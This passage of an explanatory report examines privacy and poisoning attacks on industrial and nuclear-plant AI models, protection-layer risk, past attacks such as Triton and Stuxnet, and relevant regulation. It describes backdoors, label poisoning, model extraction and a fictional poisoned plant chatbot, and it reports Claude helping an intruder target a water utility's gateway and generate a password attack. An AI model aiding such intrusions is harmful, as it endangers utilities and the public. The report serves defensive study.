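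The study's abstract mentions lessons on the trade-offs between complexity, security and computation, but gives no success rates and does not state that the hypothesis held. Adding sensors could make an attack harder, because the attacker needs the complete record, and a record from ten sensors is harder to obtain than one from a single sensor. But it could also make an attack easier. Ten readings together are more distinctive than one, which may make them easier for a model to memorise, and a model that forecasts all ten sensors gives the attacker ten errors to examine instead of one. The theorem by Gaucher and colleagues about published averages also suggests that extra sensors could help an attacker, since it applies when there are more measurements than people. A company should therefore not add sensors to a model as a privacy measure without testing the result.

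A participant in federated learning may not need membership inference to spy on another participant. *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue* (2024) describes an "honest-but-curious" participant, who follows the rules but studies the shared model. In tests on benchmark data, this participant detected subtle changes in another participant's data, in some cases long before they became obvious in the model's evaluation. A competitor might use this to find out that a factory had changed its product or that a machine was wearing out. The attack suits industrial espionage better than membership inference does because the competitor does not need a copy of the victim's records. It also weakens the argument that property inference harms nobody, because one participant's data describes one company. Help Net Security makes a similar exception for federated learning,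 where a training set may contain only one or two individuals.

The risk also remains when a model is split between a small device on the machine and a nearby server. *Practical Membership Inference Attack Against Collaborative Inference in Industrial IoT* presents a membership inference attack designed for this arrangement.

### Several models from one archive

A plant that has cleaned and labelled its historian data will probably train several models on it, perhaps one to detect leaks, another to predict bearing failures and a third to forecast energy use. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who can query all the models can learn more about the shared training data than any one of them reveals.

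An attacker can ignore an extra model, so adding one cannot weaken the best possible attack. If the models leak independently, the attacker can multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose 1% of candidate records are members and each of four models gives a ratio of 3 for one record. One model raises the probability that the record is a member from 1% to about 3%, while all four together give a ratio of 81 and raise it to 45%.

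Models trained on the same data tend to memorise some of the same things, which reduces the gain. Huang and colleagues give a formula for the degree of amplification, *α*. For *k* models that leak equally, with the same correlation *ρ* between the leaks of any two, it simplifies to

*α* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Four models with a correlation of 0.5 have an *α* of 1.6. *α* would be 4 if the models leaked independently and 1 if they all leaked the same information.

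Experiments on images and text supported the theory. In one test, the attack's AUC rose from 0.656 with three models to 0.782 with six. On a set of face photographs, the attack was 86.9% accurate, 18.4% better than the best attack on a single model. Models leaked more together when their tasks were dissimilar. When the attack already used a model that classified faces by gender, adding one that classified noses raised the AUC by 0.16, while adding one that detected hats raised it by only 0.02.

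These results may overstate the danger to a plant. Its models may use different sensors and periods, so they would share only some of their training data. Most records flagged as members would also be false positives if members were rare. If 1% of candidates were members, and error rates were equal for members and non-members, only about 6% of the flagged records would be members.

Still, a plant that tests each model separately will underestimate how much they leak together. Under differential privacy, the ε values of separate models add up, so four models with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of 4. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this raises the maximum share of members an attack can identify from 0.27% to about 5.5%. In the experiments, differential privacy made the combined attack less effective, but that attack still did better than attacks on single models. A plant that relies on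 differential privacy should therefore set one ε limit for the whole archive and divide it among the models.

### Explanations that help attackers

Operators have more reason to trust an alarm if the model shows which readings caused it. In the doctoral thesis *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology), Sánchez Collado (2026) argues that such explanations also help attackers.

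For example, in the pump model, an explanation of the blocked-outlet record might show that pressure added 2.1 to the score *z* and flow added 1.3. For the ordinary record, it would show that pressure subtracted 2.85 and flow subtracted 1.5. The two pressures differ by 3.3 bar and their contributions by 4.95, so each bar adds 1.5 to the score. The outsider can calculate the flow weight in the same way and then has the whole model.

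Without explanations, the outsider would need three exact confidence scores to work out the model's three parameters. Explanations reduce the number of queries only slightly here, but the reduction grows with the number of sensors. A model of the same type with 27 measurements would take 28 scores, but still only two explanations. Neural networks are harder to copy this way because a reading's contribution can depend on all the other readings.

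Sánchez Collado tested attacks on models for intrusion detection, power-quality recognition and industrial vision in laboratory versions of a smart grid. The thesis concludes that model explanations can guide evasion, make poisoning more efficient and help an attacker extract a model. It also reviews 34 earlier studies of attacks on grid models and finds that research has focused on integrity attacks, so there is less evidence about leaks.

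One defence in the thesis redistributes importance among the model's measurements, which should make knowing the most important one less useful. It improved robustness without much extra computation. A plant can also control who sees the explanations, showing them to the operator who has to judge an alarm but not to a supplier who only monitors the model's uptime.

### Copies that match the original

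Spirito and colleagues tested model extraction in the same INL project as the reactor backdoors. They trained a target network on one set of images, then sent it a second set and recorded its outputs. They gave the second set and those outputs to AutoKeras, a program that designs and trains neural networks automatically. The attack took about six lines of code but needed a graphics processor and plenty of memory.

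The researchers ran these tests only on images, not on their reactor data. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the copy gave the same answer as the target. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Images | Number used to train the copy | Agreement on the second set | Agreement on the target's training images | Lowest possible agreement on those training images |
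|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple network | 7,000 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 97.0 |
| Digits, larger network | 18,000 | 96.3 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| Clothing | 21,600 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Colour photographs | 18,000 | 98.4 | 93.0 | 92.3 |

The 97% agreement on digits is weak evidence that the copy learned much from the target. On the target's training images, the target was right 99.7% of the time and the copy 97.3%. Any two models with those accuracies must agree on at least 97.0% of the images, even if they are unrelated. A better test would compare the copy with a model trained on the same 7,000 images and their correct labels.

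An attacker who wants to know which faults a detector misses needs a copy that makes the same mistakes. The published figures for colour photographs imply that the copy repeated at least four-fifths of the target's errors on the second set, which the attacker had already seen. It repeated fewer than half of the target's errors on the target's training images, although the target made few errors there. The copy did the task well but was a poor guide to errors the attacker had not already found.

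The attacker also needs realistic inputs. On the harder image sets, copies trained on too few images were often only 40% to 60% accurate. For a reactor model, the attacker would need thousands of plausible readings, from the plant itself or from a good simulator. Spirito and colleagues advise developers to treat training data as highly sensitive and to control who can use it.

### The Poseidon story

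The INL study also contains a fictional account of how a leak could lead to danger. The head of a fishing company blames a nuclear plant for declining fish stocks and hires three hackers. They gain query access to Poseidon, a chatbot trained on the plant's procedures, operating logs and maintenance records. The hackers use a program to generate large numbers of prompts to draw out this material, and they use Poseidon's loss for what the story calls a membership inference attack.

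The hackers then alter the reports they have obtained and feed them back to Poseidon, which retrains continuously. Poseidon begins to recommend unnecessary changes to the control rods and cooling systems. An engineer notices that its recommendations contradict its own data, and a security specialist disconnects it before it does any damage. The specialist traces the hackers through the surge in queries.

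Membership inference has only a minor part in this plot:

| Step | What the step needs | Can membership inference provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Draw documents out of the chatbot | Query access, and a model that has memorised documents | No |
| Separate genuine passages from invented ones | The model's loss, or its probability for each word | Yes, with some errors |
| Add false records to the training data | Permission or ability to write to that data | No |
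| Change the chatbot's advice | Retraining that lets the false records through | No |
| Affect the reactor | Staff or equipment that act on the advice | No |

The second step is harder than in the story, because a chatbot that returns only text does not show its loss. The third step is a bigger problem for the plot, since it is unclear in the story how people with query access could put reports into the training data. Perhaps Poseidon is trained on its conversations, in which case the plant could remove the risk by turning that training off.

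If the hackers could write to the maintenance records, they could have added false ones without extracting anything. The stolen reports would still help them imitate the plant's format, equipment names and usual values, so a reviewer might be less likely to spot the forgeries. This is the most plausible way a leak could help a later attack on integrity. In the story it was not enough, because the engineer recognised the bad advice from its content.

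Other attacks on integrity can succeed without a leaked model. In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge fooled fault classifiers by changing a single variable in each record. They had only black-box access, so keeping the parameters secret would not have protected the classifiers. They tested the attack on data from the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant and from steel plates. The most effective white-box attack of its type changed every variable, yet their success rate was close to it on the chemical data and higher on the steel data. In a working plant, the attacker would still have to falsify a live reading.

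From membership inference alone, an attacker learns only whether one record was probably in the training data. The technique may be more useful to the plant. Gaucher and colleagues call it the simplest meaningful privacy attack and note that researchers use it to detect more serious problems, such as a model that reveals whole training documents. Poseidon's owners could have run such a test before installing Poseidon, and a bad result would have given them reason to train it on fewer documents or restrict who could query it.

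Spirito and colleagues recommend limited access, frequent audits and monitoring for unusual queries. They also suggest explanation tools, which would make it easier to see why Poseidon gave a piece of advice. Sánchez Collado's results are a reason to show those explanations only to the people who review the advice. The plant could also have stopped the attack at the third step by checking every new report against the work order or inspection it supposedly describes before using it for retraining. That check would work even if the hackers had already stolen every document Poseidon had memorised.

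## How a corrupted model could contribute to an industrial accident

In the Poseidon story, the chatbot's bad advice did no damage because an engineer noticed it in time. Designers of hazardous plants expect equipment to break and people to make mistakes, so they put several independent barriers, called protection layers, between a fault and an accident. A corrupted model is most dangerous when it weakens more than one of these layers.

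### Protection layers and the accident rate

In an invented example, a chemical reaction in a closed vessel gives off heat. If the cooling fails, the temperature and pressure rise until the vessel bursts, unless one of three layers of protection works. First, an alarm sounds so that an operator can stop the reaction. If the operator does not, an automatic trip, which is part of the safety instrumented system, stops it when the pressure crosses a limit. If the trip fails too, a relief valve opens and lets the pressure out.

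Engineers estimate how often an accident will happen with a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They multiply the frequency of the fault by the probability that each layer fails when the plant needs it. Suppose cooling fails 0.1 times a year, the operator's response to the alarm fails 1 time in 10, and the trip and the relief valve each fail 1 time in 100. Then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 accidents a year

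or one accident per million years. The table shows how this changes when layers stop working.

| Condition of the plant | Alarm response fails | Trip fails | Relief valve fails | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers in order | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 years |
| Poisoned model silences the alarm | Always | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 years |
| Trip out of action | 1 in 10 | Always | 1 in 100 | 10,000 years |
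| Same poisoned model silences the alarm and set the trip limit | Always | Always | 1 in 100 | 1,000 years |

Silencing the alarm makes accidents ten times as frequent. If the same model also gives the engineers a trip limit that is far too high, accidents become a thousand times as frequent.

The trip has its own sensors, logic and valves, but engineers still have to choose its limit. If they do this with the alarm model, or another model trained on the same archive, records that wrongly label high pressures as "normal" could raise both the alarm threshold and the trip limit. The trip could then pass every routine test with a limit that is too high, because these tests check only whether it acts at the set limit.

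*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) points out that engineers can multiply the failure probabilities of protection layers only if the layers fail independently. The international standard IEC 61511 strongly recommends that control and safety systems have separate sensors, computers, valves and power supplies. However, the two systems often exchange data over a network link, so an intruder in one may be able to reach the other.

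For a test system at Qatar University, Tantawy and colleagues estimated a 3.3% chance that a direct attack on the control system would succeed, and a 28% chance that an intruder in the safety system could move on to the control system. I assume here that a direct attack on the safety system succeeds 1% of the time, and that intruders can also move from the control system to the safety system 28% of the time. If intruders could not move between the systems, the chance of an attacker compromising both would be 0.033 × 0.01, or about 0.03%. Because they can, it is about 1.2%, or about 37 times as high.

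A shared model creates the same kind of dependence without a network link. Suppose each model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being corrupted. The accident rate rises by about 11% if the plant uses two models with separate data, one for the alarm and one for the trip limit, but doubles if it uses one model for both. When the rate doubles, almost all of the increase comes from the one case in a thousand in which the shared model is corrupted and both layers fail together.

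More reliable hardware would not solve this problem. Even with a trip that never broke down, the plant would miss a target of one accident per million years if the shared model had more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of being corrupted. Tantawy and colleagues find a similar limit for network attacks and conclude that a safety system needs a maximum acceptable probability of a successful attack as well as a reliability target.

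That probability is hard to estimate. Companies have field data on how often equipment fails, but Tantawy and colleagues say there are no agreed figures for how often attacks succeed. They based their own figures on penetration tests and a public vulnerability database, and offer them only as an illustration.

Random faults make the cooling fail 0.1 times a year, but an attacker who could make it fail could also choose when. With the alarm and the trip both out of action, each attempt would have a 1-in-100 chance of causing an accident.

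### The worst credible outcome in each role

Engineers have time to question the results of offline analysis, but an error they miss can be built into the equipment. The worst credible outcome is a wrong design limit. A model trained on falsified test data might underestimate the pressure that a runaway reaction produces, and engineers might then choose a relief valve that is too small and a trip limit that is too high. If the alarm threshold came from the same model, the alarm, trip and relief valve could all fail together. In the extreme case, every cooling failure, about one a decade, would cause an accident. The vessel could explode or, if its contents are poisonous, release them over the surrounding area. Every plant built to the same design would have the same weakness.

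This extreme case is unlikely, because an undersized relief valve still releases some pressure and engineers normally check such calculations in more than one way. Corrupted offline analysis is more likely to lead to equipment loss, for example when a maintenance model classifies a worn pump as healthy. If that pump provides cooling, safety is also affected. If it starts to fail once a year instead of once a decade, the rate of accidents caused by its failure rises tenfold, even though every protection layer still works as designed.

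The worst credible outcome for a monitoring model is a missed alarm. In the cooling example, the trip would normally stop the reaction and the plant would lose some production. A backdoor that hid a transient from INL's reactor classifier would likewise leave the reactor's automatic protection in place. Other hazards have fewer layers of protection. A slow leak of a toxic liquid might change the pressure or flow too little to trigger a trip, and a leak-detection model could be the plant's best chance of finding it. If that model had learned to classify such leaks as normal, the release could continue for hours.

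Too many alarms can also cause harm. Operators may shut down a healthy plant, which loses production. They then have to restart it, and during a restart conditions change quickly and people have to do more by hand. Operators may also stop trusting the model. Suppose that after weeks of false alarms, they dismiss half of the true ones and, as before, fail to deal with 1 in 10 of the rest. Their response then fails 55% of the time instead of 10%, and the accident rate is 5.5 times as high. This is half the increase that silencing the alarm would cause, yet an engineer who tested the model on dangerous records would find that it caught them all.

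When a model advises operators, the worst credible outcome is that they follow harmful advice. In *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies*, Case Lackner and Zarka (2026) consider it sensible to limit AI in safety-related decisions at nuclear plants to analysis and advice, but warn that a manipulated system could hide an anomaly or report a false one. They drew on a workshop of 20 technical experts and regulators held by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.

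If a corrupted model reports a false anomaly, operators could take a step suited to an event that isn't happening. The model's advice can also affect more than one layer of protection, because the operators who respond to alarms may also be able to reset or bypass a trip. If the model misclassifies a real trip as a sensor fault, they might restart a process that is still dangerous.

Case Lackner and Zarka want plants to train operators to question recommendations, but they doubt that human review is an adequate safeguard when decisions must be made in seconds. They also warn that an advisory model may fail to recognise an attack even if its training data has not been poisoned. Real operating data from nuclear plants is scarce, so developers rely heavily on synthetic data, which may not include the abnormal states that an attacker could cause.

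In closed-loop control, the worst credible outcome is that the model causes the fault that the protection layers are supposed to stop. Tantawy and colleagues analysed a simulated chemical reactor whose control system regulates liquid level and temperature, and identified two main hazards, an overflow and a runaway reaction that could melt down the reactor. A learned controller that chose the wrong amount of cooling could start a runaway reaction even if no equipment had failed.

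If such a controller caused a dangerous rise in temperature once a year, the accident rate in the cooling example would be ten times as high. If the alarm relied on the same corrupted model, the rate would be a hundred times as high, and the plant would depend on the trip and the relief valve. This is why it matters that Yokogawa kept the existing safety functions active when it connected its agents to a gas plant.

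### Earlier attacks on simulations, controllers and safety systems

Attackers have already falsified engineering results and taken over safety equipment. The following cases show what can happen when people and machines depend on corrupted software, although none of them involved an attack on a machine learning model.

The closest precedent for a wrong design limit is fast16, malicious code from about 2005 that changed the results of engineering simulations while the programs were running. The security company SentinelOne first described it publicly in April 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), fast16 also spread to other computers in the same organisation so that they would all make equivalent errors. An engineer who repeated a doubtful calculation on a colleague's computer could therefore have got the same wrong answer and mistaken it for independent confirmation.

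Symantec's *Fast16* identifies two of the targeted programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. The fast16 code interfered only with certain simulations of high explosives, lowering some of the calculated values, including pressures. Symantec concludes that the target was almost certainly research on nuclear weapons.

This selectiveness resembles that of a backdoor. In INL's reactor test, the attacker had to insert the trigger into the model's input, whereas the engineers targeted by fast16 activated it through their own work. Someone who poisons a plant's model could likewise choose as the trigger a condition that will occur naturally, such as a blocked pump outlet, and would then not need access to live readings.

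It is unclear how well fast16 worked. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* states that engineers saw no sign of anything wrong. Symantec is more cautious, noting that changing one output can make it inconsistent with others, which an expert might notice. The attackers also seem to have added support for an older version of the software after adding it for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers may have gone back to the older version because they had seen strange results.

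SentinelOne warns that small, systematic errors of this kind could degrade engineered systems over time or even contribute to catastrophic damage. Neither The Hacker News nor Symantec describes an accident caused by fast16.

Stuxnet is a precedent for attacks that make industrial control systems unsafe. This computer worm, which many people attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz to destroy its centrifuges. The Hacker News writes that the 2010 attack reportedly did substantial damage to Iran's nuclear programme. An earlier version, used in 2007, would have closed valves and could have seriously damaged the centrifuges. A poisoned controller could do similar harm, but the dangerous commands would come from the plant's own model.

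The 2017 Triton attack targeted a protection layer. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved from the business network of a Middle Eastern petrochemical plant to its operational technology, and then to its safety instrumented system. Their malware gave them complete remote control of the safety controllers. Hart Energy reports that the British government placed the plant in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts had identified it as the Petro Rabigh refinery complex.

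The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that a programmer at a Russian defence research institute and others designed the malware to make the plant's systems run unsafely while appearing normal. Fortune (2022) reports that the refinery worked with sulfur, which officials said could lead to an explosion if not properly regulated. In the cooling example, losing the trip in this way would make accidents a hundred times as frequent.

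The actual result was an unnecessary shutdown, or two according to the indictment. Bugs in the malware led several safety controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. Investigators found the malware while looking into the shutdown. According to the FBI, the attackers later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

Corrupting the data used to set a trip limit would leave no malware in the safety controller to find. The Triton malware gave its attackers direct control of that kind of controller, but an attacker who corrupted the data would have to wait for engineers to adopt the wrong limit, and they might reject it.

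Help Net Security reports that a group believed to have links to Iran has been attacking controllers in US government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March 2026. The FBI found that the attackers had manipulated the data on operators' screens. A poisoned monitoring model could have a similar effect, since operators may not respond to a fault if the readings look normal.

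### Has a poisoned model caused an accident?

There is little published evidence on this question. Help Net Security's article draws on a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. The article describes several attackers who used AI as a tool, but none who poisoned a plant's model. Case Lackner and Zarka write that no severe nuclear security incident of any kind has occurred.

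In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) note that few AI security incidents of any kind are known, but they also cite their own earlier survey, which found reports of poisoning in practice.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one. Deliberately false labels can look just like careless mistakes, so investigators could mistake an attack for poor maintenance record-keeping. They might not examine the training data at all if a stuck valve or a missed alarm seemed to explain the accident.

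### Why process knowledge limits attackers

Help Net Security argues that few cyberattacks damage machinery because few attackers know how. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder changed valve settings in a refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. Sending the commands was easy, but the attacker had to know which settings would damage the compressors.

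ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water-treatment and desalination plants, got much less far. According to the security company Darktrace, an error in the code made the malware delete itself before it could act, and the part meant to interfere with the plant was unfinished. Kaspersky's researchers describe many recent attempts on industrial systems as "either timid, lazy, or clumsy".

Label poisoning requires less knowledge in one respect. The plant's engineers have already marked which records are dangerous, so an attacker who can edit the labels could change "dangerous" to "normal" without understanding why the readings matter. Leaked procedures or maintenance records could supply more of the missing knowledge, as in the Poseidon story.

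However, poisoning is an unreliable way to cause an accident. Even with the alarm silenced and the trip limit set too high, the plant in the cooling example would average only one accident per thousand years. An attacker who wants an accident within a year would also have to make the cooling fail, which again takes process knowledge. Poisoning therefore seems less likely to cause an accident by itself than to worsen another attack or an ordinary breakdown. Closed-loop control is an exception, because a poisoned controller can also create the fault.

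### How many organisations expose their training data?

From April to July 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access. Not everyone answered every question, so the figures below do not add up to 100%.

| Answer | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Outsiders have no access to the training data | 71.6% |
| The training data is public | 6.6% |
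| Outsiders can reach both the training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% |
| The organisation fine-tunes models made by others | 48.1% |
| The organisation uses no models made by others | 24.3% |

A backdoor attack normally needs access to both the training data and the inputs, so fewer than one in twenty practitioners reported conditions in which an outsider could easily carry one out. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often give the attacker too much access. They cite a survey of 16 poisoning studies, 13 of which assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. The other three assumed even more.

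This criticism applies to the water-treatment study by Moradpoor's team, which flipped at least 10% of the labels, but less to FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack, which needed 2%.

An organisation that keeps its training data private may still have collected it from public sources, where someone could have tampered with it first. Among the practitioners who said that outsiders could not access their training data, about 10% took more than three-quarters of it from public sources. In a plant, the text used to train a language model may come from the internet, though pressure readings do not.

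The survey by Grosse and colleagues is also an imperfect guide to hazardous plants, because the largest sectors it lists are healthcare, cybersecurity and the car industry. The answers depend on what each practitioner knew and was willing to report. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards Europe and other wealthy regions, and estimate a margin of error of about 6%.

Most importantly, the figures cover only outsiders' access. The questionnaire listed a company's employees and clients as a separate group, so dozens of people inside the company may still have access to a training set that is closed to outsiders.

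### Insiders and shared suppliers

An insider can avoid both obstacles. The technician who labels pump failures already has access to the labels and knows which failures are dangerous. In the example Tantawy and colleagues analyse, an insider could also give an outside attacker the configuration details needed to manipulate the controller. The survey is therefore little reason for a plant to dismiss an attack like the one in INL's fictional story, in which an employee supplied the poisoned data.

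Insiders would face fewer obstacles, but that doesn't mean that many of them want to cause an accident, since they might be among the victims. The more plausible insider may be someone who relabels a few warnings to hide poor maintenance or avoid a costly shutdown, without intending any harm.

A shared supplier can give an outsider access to many plants at once. The US Department of Justice alleges that Russian intelligence officers hid malware, known as Havex, in legitimate updates from makers of industrial control software. It also alleges that between 2012 and 2014 they used this and other methods to install malware on more than 17,000 devices in the United States and elsewhere, including controllers at power and energy companies. Havex was malware rather than poisoned data, but a corrupted model update could reach customers by the same route.

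Nearly half the practitioners in Grosse's survey fine-tuned models that others had made, so a customer could inherit a backdoor even if its own data was secure. Case Lackner and Zarka add that nuclear plants take so long to build that a supplier may have stopped supporting its product, or gone out of business, by the time the plant opens. The operator might then have no one to ask about the original training data.

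A corrupted model shared by many plants also makes an accident at one of them much more likely. If 200 plants like the one in the cooling example have all their layers of protection working, there would be an average of one accident among them every 5,000 years. If they all use a supplier's corrupted model for both the alarm and the trip limit, there would be one every five years. An attacker who did not care which plant had the accident could wait for the cooling to fail by chance instead of making it fail.

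### Whether AI tools are closing the gap

AI tools may give outsiders some of the knowledge they lack. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One target was the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. The attacker had been looking for data to steal, and Claude identified a gateway to the utility's industrial equipment as a valuable target.

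Claude then generated an attack on the gateway's passwords, but the attack failed. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Dragos, the security company that examined the intrusion, found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any operational systems. According to Dragos, the AI models sped up the use of known methods but did not produce new ways to attack industrial equipment.

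Help Net Security goes too far in concluding that a lack of this kind of knowledge had been holding attackers back. Recognising an industrial gateway on a network is much easier than knowing which valve settings will destroy a compressor, and nothing in the Monterrey case shows that the model could have helped with the second. But the attacker had not known that the gateway existed, and more capable models may be able to explain the industrial process behind it.

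In a joint advisory published on 19 August 2026, CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that intruders were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The sectors at risk include water, energy and manufacturing. Some of the tools imitated legitimate monitoring software and could read and change a controller's memory and program. The agencies believe the attackers are mainly studying the equipment to prepare for later disruption.

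None of this is evidence that attackers have started to poison plant models. Someone who can already change a controller's program can cause damage faster that way than by editing training labels and waiting for the plant to retrain. But an intruder who can change a controller's data can also falsify the readings the controller sends to the historian, and those readings may later become training data. If the plant discovered such an intrusion, it would have to check the historian's data as well as its controllers before retraining any model.

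## What nuclear regulators, European law and security agencies require

Whether a plant has to check its training data after an intrusion depends on where it is and what its models do. Western security agencies and the nuclear regulators of the US, UK and Canada have published advice on manipulated training data, but the advice is not itself legally binding. The EU's AI Act will require protection against data poisoning for some industrial models, though not before December 2027.

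### Nuclear regulators

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out their joint position in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They state that the paper represents neither requirements nor guidance, and that one regulator's acceptance of an AI system does not commit the others.

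The paper's only direct reference to poisoning is a remark that someone could target a system through the data used to train it. The regulators are more concerned with what happens when a model fails for any reason. They distinguish two situations in which a failure could seriously affect safety:

- Staff have time to check the output, for example when AI helps to design or maintain a safety system. The regulators want robust verification, because an error that nobody notices could do serious harm.
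- Staff have no time to check, as with AI that controls or protects a reactor directly. Either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to make up for its failure.

A model with no safety function can also make a reactor less safe. In the regulators' example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each turbine trip can lead to a reactor trip. If the reactor's protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, an increase from one demand a year to three cuts the average time between failures from 10,000 years to about 3,300, even though the protection system itself has not changed.

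CNSC, ONR and NRC also write that there is no method for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of its safety. This is a problem for the layer-of-protection calculation, which needs a failure probability for every layer. The regulators suggest relying instead on the equipment around the model, such as a conventional system that limits its outputs.

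Existing national rules require nuclear operators to show that they have adequately controlled the risks of their activities, which would include the risk of a poisoned model. But the standards that support this requirement were not written with AI in mind, so operators have to work out which parts apply and fill the gaps. An operator that installed a reactor event classifier like INL's, for example, would have to decide for itself how much evidence about the labels was enough. The regulators do not expect AI standards for the nuclear industry in the near future.

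According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *AI in nuclear operations*, about 30 regulators, operators, vendors and technologists met in Toronto in October 2025 for the agency's RegLab project. They discussed a mock safety and security case for the hypothetical anomaly detector described earlier. RegLab is sometimes called a trial, but it did not test AI in a plant. One proposed use of the detector was to justify running a reactor closer to its operating limits. A poisoned detector would be more dangerous in that use, because a smaller fault could push the reactor past a limit.

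Participants responded by insisting on diverse and redundant barriers, Nuclear News reports. They suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, and restricting the AI to conditions it was trained on. According to the OECD NEA, they thought explainable AI was not enough on its own where safety was at stake. The 2026 report on the exercise recommends working groups to develop good practice, so it creates no duties either. The project is due to end in September 2027, and AI and cyber security are among the topics listed for later rounds (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025, *International Regulatory Sandbox*).

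On 30 April 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved a research project on securing AI, *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies*, and then invited research proposals. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* mentions data manipulation among the risks behind the project. The project's results may inform later guidance, but it places no obligations on plants.

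### When the EU's AI Act applies

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. An industrial model can fall into this category if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, which the Act lists as critical infrastructure. It can also qualify as a safety component of a product that already needs an independent assessment under EU law, such as some pressure equipment.

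As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. For critical infrastructure, Recital 55 narrows this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Recitals, which form the Act's explanatory introduction, help courts interpret the law but are not themselves binding. The table applies these texts to the kinds of models discussed in earlier sections.

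| Model | Is it high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Water-pressure monitor at a waterworks | Probably | Recital 55 gives this as an example |
| Detector of tampering at a waterworks | Probably not, if that is its only purpose | Recital 55 excludes components used solely for cybersecurity |
| Learned controller for chlorine dosing | Unclear | Its failure could endanger people, but the plant needs it to function |
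| Yield model at a chemical plant | Probably not | Chemical production is not on the list, and the model has no safety function |

As the second row shows, the water-treatment detector that Moradpoor's team attacked could fall outside the Act's protection against poisoning, even though its failure could let an intruder change the chlorine dose unnoticed. An operator that also used the detector to spot equipment faults would find it harder to argue that it served only cybersecurity.

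### What Article 15 asks for

Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure. Providers must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components and "confidentiality attacks". The article doesn't define confidentiality attacks, but membership inference and model inversion both fit the term, and recital 76 names membership inference.

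Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds, such as how many flipped labels a detector should withstand or what ε would adequately protect against membership inference. Technical standards may eventually supply them. Until then, a provider could cite a certificate against 16 flips as evidence of resilience, and a regulator would have no figure in the law to compare it with.

The article's general resilience requirement refers to "unauthorised third parties". A technician who labels pump failures is authorised and is not a third party in the ordinary sense. The more specific passage on data poisoning has no such restriction, so it probably covers insiders, but the wording is not ideal for a threat that often comes from them.

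Article 10 is in some ways more useful against false labels. It requires providers to manage how they collect, label and clean data, and to make the data as free of errors as possible for its purpose. This applies to honest mistakes as well as sabotage, so nobody has to prove intent. Article 15 also requires providers of models that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This could happen if a plant labelled every dismissed alarm "normal" and retrained the model on those labels.

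These duties fall mainly on the provider, usually the company that develops the model. A plant that builds a high-risk model for its own use is a provider too. A plant that buys one has lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it and monitoring how it works. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

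The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the Act's own list and in August 2027 for regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the list and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The list covers waterworks and power stations. Systems already in use before the duties start are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Plants could therefore run older models outside these rules for years, and it is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a design change.

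### Signed data and its limits

The most detailed technical advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Like ForHumanity's audit criteria, it is not law, but owners of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to review it, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

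The agencies recommend protecting a training set in four steps:

1. Record where each piece of data came from, in a ledger that lets people add entries but not alter old ones.
2. Calculate a cryptographic hash of the data, which is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one label.
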